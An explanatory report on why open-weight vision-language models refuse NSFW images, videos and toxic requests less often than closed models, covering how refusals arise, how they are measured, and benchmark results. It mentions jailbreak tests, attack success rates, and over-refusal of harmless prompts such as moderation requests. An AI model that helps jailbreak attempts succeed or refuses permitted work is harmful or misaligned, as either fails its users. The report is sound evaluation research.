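# Why open-weight multimodal models refuse toxic and NSFW prompts less often than closed ones

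## What open and closed multimodal models are, and where a refusal comes from

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It is the most common kind of multimodal model, which is a model that handles more than one type of input. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts. They also upload pornography, footage of killings and racist memes, and ask about them. The model may comply, or it may refuse by replying with a sentence or two that declines the request. In most published tests, models that anyone can download refuse less often than commercial ones that run only on company servers.

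NSFW, short for "not safe for work", covers sexual and graphically violent content, and some benchmarks also count hate speech. A toxic prompt requests or indirectly invites abusive, hateful, sexual or otherwise harmful text. The two often occur together, but a user can also attach a pornographic picture to an innocent question, or ask for a racist joke about a photograph of a bus stop. Refusal is not always the right response. *VHELM* (2024), an early test suite that covered 22 VLMs, scored toxicity by whether a model could tell a hateful meme from a harmless one, and safety by whether it withheld answers that would hurt people. A model that refused everything would do badly on the toxicity test and very well on the safety test.

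### Open-weight, closed-weight and open-source

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machines, inspect it and change it. A closed-weight model stays on servers belonging to its developer or a licensed host. Users reach it through an app or program that sends requests to a server address, called an endpoint.

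Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall an open one. For example, when Moonshot AI of Beijing launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, customers could use it only through the company's own servers. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

"Open-source" is a stricter term, though benchmark papers and news reports often treat it as a synonym. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, asks for three things from an AI system: the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. When volunteers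 tried the definition on existing models, Pythia and OLMo passed while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, as the answers to common questions in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* record. (The organisation adds that these results certify nothing.)

Kimi K3 also falls short. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that Moonshot has not released the complete training data. The licence also requires a company that sells access to models as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

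Open weights let an outsider measure what a model refuses, but most open-weight releases don't include the training data. Without that data, or at least an honest description of it, the outsider can't find out whether the developer removed explicit pictures before training.

### Which models stand on which side

Benchmark papers are a fair guide to whether a model is open or closed, since testers must either download it or pay for access. *KMMMU* (2026), which tests VLMs on questions in Korean, and *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), which tests them on languages with more than one writing system, together sort most of the model families in refusal studies into open and closed.

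| Family | Developer | Weights | Release checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | Alibaba | Open | Qwen3-VL | *KMMMU* |
| InternVL | OpenGVLab | Open | InternVL2.5 | *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* |
| Gemma | Google | Open | Gemma 3 | *KMMMU* |
| Llama | Meta | Open | Llama 4 | *KMMMU* |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Open | Kimi K3 | The Indian Express |
| GPT | OpenAI | Closed | GPT-5 | *KMMMU* |
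| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | Claude Opus 4.5 | *KMMMU* |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* |

Pixtral is also open-weight. The French company Mistral published the weights of these vision models in 2024, and researchers at the security group F5 Labs list Mistral among the sources of open-weight models in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The closed families have had newer releases than the ones in the table, but their developers' general practice had not changed by July 2026. That month, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) described Google and OpenAI as offering mostly closed models and Anthropic as selling closed ones.

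Some companies make both open and closed models, sometimes within a single family. Google has the open Gemma and the closed Gemini. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and kept its weights closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The model takes images and video, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). The next month Alibaba released the weights of a smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which also has multimodal input (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Comparing such pairs holds the developer constant, but it is a poor test of the effect of open weights because the models differ so much in size. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and its open relative, going by its name, has about 35 billion.

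### The parts of a VLM and the order of training

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers (vectors), one for each small patch. A connector, usually a small neural network that papers also call a projector or merger, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, called the backbone, then writes the answer.

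In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder $E$ maps an image $x$ to $n$ patch vectors, $V = E(x)$. The projector $P$ maps each of these into the backbone's space, $Z = P(V)$. The backbone then receives the sequence $[Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)]$, where $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the user's question $q$ converted into vectors. It processes patches and words as items in one sequence.

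Alibaba's Qwen3-VL follows this plan with some refinements. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its merger compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, which in text is roughly a short word or part of one. Further connectors take features from three levels of the encoder and add them inside the first three layers of the backbone.

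Developers usually build the parts separately and join them late. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the common order. Developers first pretrain the encoder, then align the connector with an existing language model. Next they tune all the parts together on instructions, which includes visual instruction tuning, or training on examples made up of an image, a question and an answer. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A published VLM may not have gone through every stage. ZAYA1-VL's developers, for example, left reinforcement learning for later.

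During alignment, developers usually freeze the encoder and the backbone, so training doesn't change their weights. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this lets the language model start to receive visual features without disturbing what it has already learned. If the backbone had learned to refuse certain written requests, that training is still intact at this point.

Qwen3-VL's backbone stayed fixed during the alignment stage, which used about 67 billion tokens. The next three stages trained every part of the model, on roughly 1 trillion, 1 trillion and 100 billion tokens, so about 97% of the multimodal pretraining tokens could alter the backbone. Post-training then had three phases: worked examples of long reasoning, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning. None of the three is named as a safety phase. A developer who wants refusals has to add examples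 or rewards for them to phases like these.

Some newer models learn from text and images together instead of adding vision later. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* describes native multimodal pretraining, in which the model trains on images while it is still learning language. Moonshot describes Kimi K3's vision as native and, in a statement carried in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, says it trained the image encoder from scratch. For a model trained on both together, it makes less sense to ask how adding vision changed the backbone's refusals.

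### One request, from upload to answer

Suppose that a user uploads a sexually explicit photograph and types "describe this image".

A user of a hosted service sends the picture to a server, where the operator may run a separate classifier on it before the VLM receives anything. If the classifier flags the picture, the operator can stop the request there, and the user gets a notice or an apology that the VLM didn't write.

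If the request goes through, the encoder and the connector convert the photograph into visual tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, these simply go into the backbone's context like the embedding of any other token. Say the encoder produces a grid of 64 by 64 features. A merger of the Qwen3-VL type reduces that to 32 by 32, or 1,024 visual tokens, and the user's request adds three words. The three words are harmless. They would be just as suitable for a holiday snapshot, and whatever might set off a refusal lies entirely in the visual tokens. (A video takes much the same route as a series of frames. Qwen3-VL adds a written timestamp to each group of them.)

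The backbone generates its reply one token at a time. It produces a refusal such as "I can't help with that" through the same process as a caption, when training has made those words likely after that kind of input. On a hosted service, the operator may also check the finished text and replace it with a stock message.

Four things can decide the outcome. One is the training data, which determines whether the model can recognise what the photograph shows and has the words to describe it. If the developer had removed all explicit pictures, the model might describe the photograph as two people resting on a bed. The user would get nothing explicit, but the model wouldn't have refused. Developers do filter their data, but their descriptions don't make clear exactly what they removed. The Qwen Team excluded "harmful or low-value categories" of web documents from part of Qwen3-VL's training material,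 and the examples it gives are advertisements, promotional content and clickbait.

Safety tuning, the training after pretraining that establishes which requests a model refuses and how, can make a model refuse when it recognizes toxic or NSFW content. For image prompts, the tuning has to work on images. If the backbone learned to refuse only from written requests, the words "describe this image" contain little that would trigger a refusal.

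At least at Google, a hosted model is separate from the filter on the server, which customers can switch off. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026), a study of how consistently VLMs handle different scripts, used Gemini with every harm category set to a level that blocks nothing, "to prevent refusal on research data", even though the study had nothing to do with pornography or violence. *VHELM* had already listed two versions of Gemini 1.5 with the label "No safety block" in 2024. Other safeguards may still stand between the customer and the model, since a customer can switch off only what the company has made adjustable.

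The developer's content policy affects refusals indirectly, through the other three. It determines which examples the people doing the safety tuning mark for refusal and how strict the filter is. One company may want its model to describe the photograph frankly for a content moderator, while another wants the model to refuse no matter who asks. If the policy permits a description, a model that gives one is working as intended, even if a benchmark counts the answer as a failure.

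The user sees only the final answer and usually cannot tell which of these produced it. An apology may come from the backbone or from a filter, and a vague caption may reflect missing training data or deliberate tuning towards discretion. Developers of hosted systems deliberately layer safeguards so that if one fails, another may still hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth. Each added safeguard makes it harder to tell from the final answer what any single one did.

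This affects comparisons between open and closed models. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* uses a typical setup, with closed models running on their companies' servers and six open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware. A refusal test with that setup would compare bare weights with whole systems. According to Help Net Security, which summarises guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, closed-weight models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring from the provider, while open-weight models often come as bare files. A host can add a filter to an open-weight model, and the largest ones are commonly hosted. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so most of its users will run it on somebody else's servers. A low refusal rate in a local test therefore describes the weights and may not match what users of a hosted copy experience.

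How large is the gap in refusals between open-weight and closed-weight multimodal models? Does it come from the training data, the safety tuning, the filter on the server or the developer's policy?

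## How refusal and NSFW detection are measured

Researchers compare refusals by sending several models the same prompts and counting how many each one declines. Two studies can use similar pictures and still rank the models differently, because the researchers ask different questions about the pictures and disagree over whether a model should refuse.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refuse-to-answer rate (RtA) is the share of test prompts that a model declines to answer:

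$$\mathrm{RtA} = \frac{\text{prompts refused}}{\text{prompts sent}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) applies to adversarial prompts, which someone has written to draw harmful material out of the model. It is the share of them that work:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{adversarial prompts that draw a response judged harmful}}{\text{adversarial prompts sent}}$$

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of 17 open and 4 proprietary models, used both rates. For the task of describing 500 NSFW pictures, it reported RtA and a toxicity score for the models' text. For the jailbreak tasks, whose prompts try to obtain content that the model would refuse if asked plainly, it reported RtA and ASR.

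The two rates need not add up to one, because a model can give a harmless answer without refusing. Suppose testers send 100 adversarial prompts to model A. It refuses 40 and gives a harmful answer to 25. The other 35 answers are harmless: some misread the picture, some change the subject, and some are too general to be useful. Model A therefore has an RtA of 0.40 and an ASR of 0.25, which add up to 0.65. Model B refuses 10 of the same prompts, answers 25 harmfully and answers 65 harmlessly. Its RtA of 0.10 would make it look far less safe than model A, even though the two models have the same ASR.

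The sum can also exceed one, because a reply may apologize and then supply what the user asked for. Testers who check separately for apologies and harmful content will count that reply twice. If 60 of 100 replies contain an apology and 50 contain harmful content, the rates add up to 1.10, and at least ten replies contain both.

A weak model may get a low ASR because it misunderstands the prompts. A high RtA is a good result only if the prompts deserve a refusal, since refusing harmless prompts is over-refusal.

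### Classifiers, judges and human raters

The simplest way to find refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This misses refusals in unusual wording and wrongly counts apologies for being unable to read a blurry picture. A trained classifier can do better. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, fine-tuned a small language model to sort replies to a multiple-choice question by the option chosen, with a separate class for replies that chose none. It was nearly 100% accurate on held-out replies, but these came from the same eight models as the training replies, so it might do worse on a model that refuses in a different style.

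Deciding whether an answer is toxic is harder. An automatic toxicity classifier scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, on how abusive or offensive it is likely to seem. Vocabulary can mislead the classifier, since a clinical description of a pornographic picture contains many of the words that appear in obscene abuse, while a racist stereotype can be phrased politely. Refusals also lower a model's average toxicity score, so that average means little without the RtA. If a model's answers average 0.6 and it starts refusing half of the prompts with an apology that scores 0, its average falls to 0.3 although the remaining answers are as toxic as before.

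Many researchers now use a language model to judge answers. In *OutSafe-Bench*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) had a jury of five models rate each answer for nine kinds of risk, with 0 meaning completely safe. On 936 answers, the rank correlation between the jury's ratings and human ratings was 0.57, where 1 means both put the answers in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. According to the supplement, the correlation was 0.77 for images and 0.31 for video, but the video figure is based on 18 clips and could easily be due to chance.

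The five jurors were also among the nine models under test, and their votes had nearly equal weight, so about a fifth of each juror's score came from its own vote. Yan and colleagues argue that models don't need to be excluded from judging themselves because the weighting limits any one model's influence. They don't report the scores without self-judgments, which would show whether this is true. It is also unclear how much a jury improves on a single judge. In the main paper, the correlation with human ratings is 0.568 for the jury and 0.559 for a single judge, while in the supplement the figures are 0.506 and 0.421.

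Human judgments are also an unreliable standard. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled nearly 13,000 images as safe, unsafe or unusable. Their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Qu, Backes and Zhang later asked three experts to decide only whether some of the unsafe images showed a particular thing, such as cyberbullying, and agreement rose to 0.68. People seem to agree more readily on what a picture shows than on whether it is unsafe.

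Labels can also be wrong. In *VModA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an image moderation system on a pornography test set of 8,595 images, and it passed 82 that were labelled as pornographic. When they checked those 82, they found that 62 were mislabelled. Some were ordinary frames from pornographic videos. The 62 errors were less than 1% of the set, but labels were wrong much more often in a set of 2,000 Facebook memes. Annotators rechecked 489 disputed labels there and overturned 356, nearly 18% of the set.

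### Recognising, labelling and declining

Papers use "NSFW detection" for three abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Recognition is identifying what a picture shows. Labelling is correctly telling a moderator whether the picture breaks a rule. Declining is refusing a user's request to describe the picture.

In the earlier example of a user who uploads an explicit photograph and asks for a description, the model might reply, "A sexually explicit photograph of two adults." This reply fails a refusal test because the model answered, but it passes a recognition test because the description is accurate. The reply "Two people resting on a bed" would fail both tests, yet produce the same RtA as the accurate description. The reply "I can't help with that" would pass the refusal test, but it couldn't be scored for recognition because it doesn't describe the image.

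Qu, Backes and Zhang measured recognition and labelling on the same pictures. They collected 1,567 images of 75 "unsafe concepts", including swastikas, sexual harassment and assaults, and tested seven open-weight models and GPT-4V, an early vision model from OpenAI. To test recognition, they asked each model to choose which of four concepts an image showed. To test labelling, they asked questions such as whether the image was safe to view on social media.

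LLaVA-7B, a small open-weight model, picked the right concept 93% of the time but called only 37% of the images unsafe. For GPT-4V, the figures were 97% and about 70%. When the researchers replaced the picture with a blank one and named the concept in words, each of the eight models called between 81% and 95% of the concepts unsafe. The open-weight models' backbones had evidently learned that cyberbullying is bad. But when LLaVA-7B was shown a picture of cyberbullying, it attended to the person and the laptop but not to the insult written across the image.

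Adding context to the question changed the verdicts a great deal. LLaVA-7B gave the right answer for 95% of images when the question described a risky use, such as posting an extremist symbol to promote something. When the question described a legitimate use, such as a documentary about extremist movements, it was right only 26% of the time. Its objections rose from 37% of images with no context to roughly three-quarters with a legitimate use, presumably because the question now contained words like "extremist". Its low score on the plain question may reflect the wording as much as its ability to judge pictures.

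Refusals complicate the comparison with GPT-4V. In the recognition test, a third of replies chose no option, often because the model refused, and the researchers excluded these from the scores. GPT-4V's recognition score therefore covers only the images for which it chose an option. In the labelling test, the researchers counted a refusal as "unsafe". They mention that GPT-4V often refused unsafe images, so some of its lead in labelling may come from refusals.

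### Vision-language models as moderators

Social networks need to find NSFW pictures, and a VLM can in principle apply any rules a moderator writes. Refusal is unhelpful in this setting.

*UnsafeBench* is now mainly of historical interest. Qu, Shen and colleagues kept about 10,000 of the images they had labelled, some from the web and some AI-generated, and asked GPT-4V and two open-weight models to classify each as safe or unsafe. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

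| Images | GPT-4V (closed) | InstructBLIP (open) | LLaVA (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.709 | 0.559 | 0.549 |
| Sexual | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
| Violence | 0.738 | 0.615 | 0.550 |
| Hate | 0.423 | 0.270 | 0.210 |
| Harassment | 0.681 | 0.368 | 0.189 |
| Self-harm | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 |

GPT-4V scored higher than the open-weight models overall, but its lead was much smaller on sexual images than on harassment, and LLaVA matched it on self-harm. GPT-4V's overall score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the prompt, a spread equal to two-thirds of its lead over the open-weight models. It also flagged 42.5% of the harmless images in the hate category. Some of these false alarms may have been refusals, since *UnsafeBench*, too, counts a refusal as "unsafe".

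In *VModA*, Bao and colleagues asked GPT-4o and three open-weight models whether 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral pictures broke a rule against pornography. They scored refusals as errors.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Share of errors that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 92.7% | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Open | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | Open | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | Open | 49.0% | 77.2% |

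Two of the open-weight models did no better than chance, and most of their errors were refusals. GPT-4o, the closed model, never refused. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the question, which asked for a verdict rather than NSFW text. So closed models, which usually refuse more, can refuse less when the user is asking for moderation.

The scoring rule greatly affects the measured accuracy here. DeepSeek-VL made 1,016 errors, of which about 719 were refusals. It correctly passed 966 of the neutral pictures, so at most 34 of the refusals were for neutral pictures and at least 685 were for pornographic ones. The *UnsafeBench* rule would count those 685 as correct, which would raise the model's accuracy to about 84%. The same calculation gives MiniCPM-V an accuracy between 77% and 88%.

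DeepSeek-VL was still a poor moderator. The figures imply that it explicitly flagged no more than about 30 of the pornographic pictures and passed more than 250, so it was usually wrong when it gave a verdict. On other material, the open-weight models tended to flag too much. DeepSeek-VL labelled 82% of the photographs of protests with almost no violence as violent, MiniCPM-V 58% and LLaVA 46%, on the grounds that a protest might lead to conflict.

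VModA is a system built around a VLM. It reduces refusals, enlarges parts of the picture and has a separate language model assess the VLM's descriptions. The system classified 96.2% of the pornography set correctly with MiniCPM-V and 98.5% with GPT-4o. Bao and colleagues did not retrain MiniCPM-V, and the helper model works from text alone, so MiniCPM-V must already have been able to recognize what was in the pictures, and its 49% result was mostly due to refusal.

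The table below sets out how each test treats a model that refuses when shown an explicit picture.

| Test | What the model has to do | How the researchers score a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *MultiTrust* | Describe the picture | Success |
| Qu, Backes and Zhang, recognition | Choose the concept it shows | Left out |
| Qu, Backes and Zhang, labelling | Say whether it is safe | "Unsafe", so correct |
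| Qu, Shen and colleagues, *UnsafeBench* | Classify it as safe or unsafe | "Unsafe", so correct |
| Bao and colleagues, *VModA* | Say whether it breaks a rule | Error |

### What open-weight models can recognise

*OutSafe-Bench* seems well suited to testing whether open-weight models refuse less because they fail to notice NSFW content, since it is larger than the other tests and includes newer models. Yan and colleagues assembled 4,500 images, along with text, audio and video. They gave nine models the images with the instruction "Describe this image". The jury then rated the descriptions, with lower scores meaning less risk.

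| Model | Weights | Risk score, all images | Violence and hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Open | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Closed | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.77 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 0.79 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 0.89 | 2.04 |
| Ernie 4.0 | Closed | 1.10 | 2.26 |
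| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 1.14 | 2.47 |

The two open-weight models rank second and third on images, ahead of every model from OpenAI and Google. Only three of the nine models could take video. Qwen scored 1.02 on it, and the two Gemini models scored 2.15 and 2.41.

This result does not show that open-weight models are safer with NSFW pictures. The jurors saw only the text of each description. An accurate description of a stabbing is violent to read, while "a crowd in a street" is not, so a low score can mean that the model chose to leave out the violence, refused to answer or failed to recognise what was in the picture. The researchers also excluded images that a model could not describe accurately, which removes failures that a test of recognition would need to count. None of the nine risk categories is sexual content. According to the supplement, the researchers labelled refusals for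 separate analysis, but the tables of results contain no refusal rates.

It is also not certain which models produced the open-weight scores. Yan and colleagues state that they ran all nine models from officially released weights, which cannot be true of Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini. The names Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 normally refer to language models that take no images. An error message in the supplement refers to a different Qwen model, made for audio, on an Alibaba server. If the "open" models ran on hosted endpoints, filters may have affected their answers.

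The other tests are more informative, and their results for sexual images are similar. LLaVA came within about three percentage points of GPT-4o on the pornography set in *VModA*, and both models refused very rarely. The open-weight models were also fairly close to GPT-4V on sexual images in *UnsafeBench*. If a model can label a photograph as pornographic but still describes it to anyone who asks, the reason is not that it failed to recognise the content.

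Open-weight models don't all recognize concepts equally well, however. In the test by Qu, Backes and Zhang, Qwen2-VL and two versions of InstructBLIP picked the right concept only 45% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers attribute the low scores to the test's format, because the wrong options easily distracted these models, which sometimes chose none of the options. InstructBLIP did call about half of the same pictures unsafe when asked directly. The researchers may well be right, but nobody has repeated the test in a form that would rule out weak vision.

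With hateful material, open-weight models may be worse at judging the content as well as at refusing. On a set of COVID-19 memes in *VModA*, GPT-4o labelled 66% correctly and the best open-weight model, LLaVA, 50%. LLaVA refused to judge about 9% of the memes, which could explain more than half of the difference but not all of it. On the Facebook memes, the scores were 63% and 56%, a gap much smaller than the share of labels in that set that annotators later overturned. A model can give a wrong verdict on a meme because it fails to recognize a symbol, misinterprets the joke, or interprets both correctly but classifies the result as not hateful. The full *VModA* system has its VLM describe what an image might mean, but the models scored here, like those in *UnsafeBench*, had to give only a verdict, so their scores can't distinguish between these causes.

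The recognition test also uses old models. Its newest open-weight model is Qwen2-VL, and its only closed model is GPT-4V. Applying its results to Qwen3-VL or Gemma 3 assumes that recognition has not got worse since then. That assumption is reasonable for pornography but less safe for memes, whose meaning depends on slang and current events. Settling the question would require a test that shows the same pictures to current open-weight and closed models. It would ask each model to recognize the content, moderate it and simply describe it, and count refusals separately for each type of request.

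## Refusal of NSFW images, NSFW videos and toxic requests

Two research groups have counted refusals across large sets of open-weight and closed-weight models, one using NSFW images and the other NSFW videos. In both tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused far more often than the open-weight models, but Google's closed-weight models refused NSFW videos about as rarely as the open-weight ones. Both groups also sent the models harmful written requests, which most open-weight models refused much more often than the images or videos.

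### NSFW images

*MultiTrust* (2024) had 21 models describe 500 NSFW pictures. Zhang and colleagues later expanded it to 30 models, 7 of them closed, as MultiTrust-X. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the open-weight models refused none of the NSFW pictures. GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused 69.5% on average. GPT-4V refused 59.8%, which implies a rate of about 79% for Claude 3.

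The table gives the individual results behind these averages for four models from 2023 and early 2024. The fourth column shows refusals of a harmful request written inside a picture. The last column shows how accurately each model identified the risks of everyday objects in a separate set of pictures.

| Model | Weights | NSFW images refused | Requests inside an image refused | Toxicity of replies to NSFW images (0 to 1) | Risks identified |
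|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Closed | 59.8% | 99.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| MiniGPT-4-Llama2 | Open | 34.0% | 79.5% | 0.46 | 42.9% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Open | 0.2% | 50.0% | 0.53 | 73.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Open | 0.0% | 14.5% | 0.62 | 81.0% |

A refusal rate of 0.2% on 500 pictures is a single refusal. MiniGPT-4-Llama2 was the exception among the open models, with about 170 refusals. It was also the worst of the four at identifying risks, while mPLUG-Owl2, which described every NSFW picture, was the best. The risk test used ordinary objects rather than pornography, so it measures a different kind of recognition, but its results don't support the idea that open-weight models describe NSFW pictures because they are bad at noticing danger. The backbone can't explain the difference between MiniGPT-4-Llama2 and mPLUG-Owl2, since both were built on Llama 2.

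GPT-4V's replies were much less toxic on average than the other models', probably almost entirely because it refused to describe more of the pictures. If its refusals scored close to zero and counted towards the average, its actual descriptions must have averaged about 0.6, roughly the same as mPLUG-Owl2's.

All four models refused more of the written requests than of the NSFW pictures. InternLM-XComposer2 refused half of the written requests, so it had evidently learned to refuse some things, but when asked to describe NSFW pictures, it refused only one in 500.

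Zhang and colleagues also ranked all 30 models by their average score for safety, truthfulness, robustness, fairness and privacy. Two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic took the top four places. Phi-3.5-Vision, an open-weight model from Microsoft, came fifth with 66.3 out of 100. The other three closed models scored lower, with 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus, 61.6 for Tencent's Hunyuan-V and 59.6 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Five open-weight models finished ahead of Gemini. Most of the score doesn't measure refusal, so the ranking is a poor guide to how models handle NSFW content, but it shows how much closed models differ. Zhang and colleagues attribute Phi-3.5-Vision's position to its safety tuning before release, which they say most open models lacked.

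### Hateful memes in *VHELM*

The 2024 comparison in *VHELM* states that the worst closed model beat the best open-weight one on toxicity, which is hard to reconcile with its own data. The only toxicity task was deciding whether a meme is hateful, and the open-weight IDEFICS 2, with 8 billion parameters, scored highest. It was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 61.3% for GPT-4V, 61.1% for GPT-4o, 46.4% for Claude 3 Opus and 43.4% for Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision.

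Some of the other open-weight models did very badly. The two versions of PaliGemma, a small model from Google, scored 32.7% and 18.7% on a question with only two possible answers, which is too low to result from misjudging memes at random. The likely reason is that the model had to reply with a single letter. *VHELM* notes that open-weight models often ignored such instructions and wrote long sentences instead, which the scoring counted as wrong. A refusal would also have counted as wrong, so the low scores of some closed models may include refusals.

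In a second test, *VHELM* gave the models harmful instructions embedded in pictures, and it concludes that VLMs refuse them. However, it measured the share of replies that an automatic classifier found toxic, which was 0.3% for IDEFICS 2 and zero for GPT-4o. The classifier looks for abusive language, so it would pass a polite step-by-step guide to marketing a fake diet pill. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often either model refused.

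### NSFW videos

In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 5 closed and 18 open-weight models on a benchmark called Trust-videoLLMs. They ran the open models on local hardware but accessed the closed ones through the developers' servers, so a closed model's refusal could have come from a filter rather than the model itself. One task was to describe videos of pornography, violence, self-harm and hate speech, taken from two public datasets and YouTube. Each model received at most 64 frames per video.

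The researchers searched the replies for refusal phrases to calculate the refusal rate, used an automatic classifier to rate how toxic the wording was, and used DeepSeek, a language model, to check whether each reply was harmful or broke a content policy. The table shows the refusal rate and, in the last column, the share of replies that DeepSeek labelled harmless, for 12 of the 22 models with published results.

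| Model | Weights | Videos refused | Replies judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 73.9% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 64.6% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 13.9% | 60.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | Open | 13.9% | 60.0% |
| LongVA-7B | Open | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 9.2% | 30.8% |
| Oryx-34B | Open | 9.2% | 95.4% |
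| Oryx1.5-7B | Open | 6.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 4.6% | 46.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | Open | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 1.5% | 26.2% |

Across all the published results, the five closed models refused 37% of the videos on average, while the 17 open-weight models refused 6%. Among the closed models, the two Claude models and GPT-4o averaged 58%, but the two Gemini models averaged 5%, slightly less than the open-weight models. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had the lowest share of harmless replies of any model in the test.

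Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to better training data and safety tuning at the closed developers, though they could not inspect either. Gemini's low refusal rate doesn't fit that explanation well, because Google has ample resources for both. The researchers suggest that Google may have designed Gemini to give more direct answers. If so, Google chose the low refusal rate, and the developers of some open-weight models could have done the same.

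Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a refusal rate of 5.8% in the main table but 4.6% in the appendix. The text twice gives the Claude models' refusal rate for NSFW content as up to 79%, but the highest rate in the full results is 73.9%. The 79% may come from the jailbreak test, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 78.8% of the prompts.

The number of videos is also uncertain. The paper reports 100, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate of 1.5% would not be a whole number of videos out of 100. Every refusal rate in the appendix corresponds to a whole number out of 65. With 65 videos, Claude 4 Sonnet would have refused 48, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42, GPT-4o 23 and Gemini 1.5 Pro one. In a set this small, the six-video difference between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4o and the best open-weight models, 23 videos against 9, is less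 likely to be. The difference between the Claude models and the open-weight models is far too large to be due to chance.

The newest model in the study is the May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Neither Trust-videoLLMs nor MultiTrust-X includes Qwen3-VL, Kimi K3 or GPT-5, so these gaps may differ in size among current models.

### What the phrase search counted

Wang and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "I'm sorry" and "not appropriate", but also "public", "unknown" and "please note". If every response containing a listed phrase counts as a refusal, so would a frank description of a fight in a public square. Only actual answers can be miscounted this way, and the open-weight models answered nearly every time. Their true refusal rate may therefore be below 6%, unless the search also missed many refusals in unusual wording.

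In another task in the same study, the measured refusal rate depended heavily on how refusals were detected. The researchers showed each model pairs of videos with opposing viewpoints, asked which it preferred, and searched the replies for refusals using both a phrase search and a trained classifier. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the phrase search found refusals in 78% of the replies and the classifier found none. For GPT-4o, the figures were 18% and 2%. Wang and colleagues regard the phrase search as a way to catch refusals that the classifier misses, and the classifier probably did miss some of Claude's. But nobody checked the replies by hand, so the true rate could be anywhere in between. MultiTrust-X used a trained classifier and GPT-4 to detect refusals, which is one reason not to compare its rates for images directly with these rates for videos.

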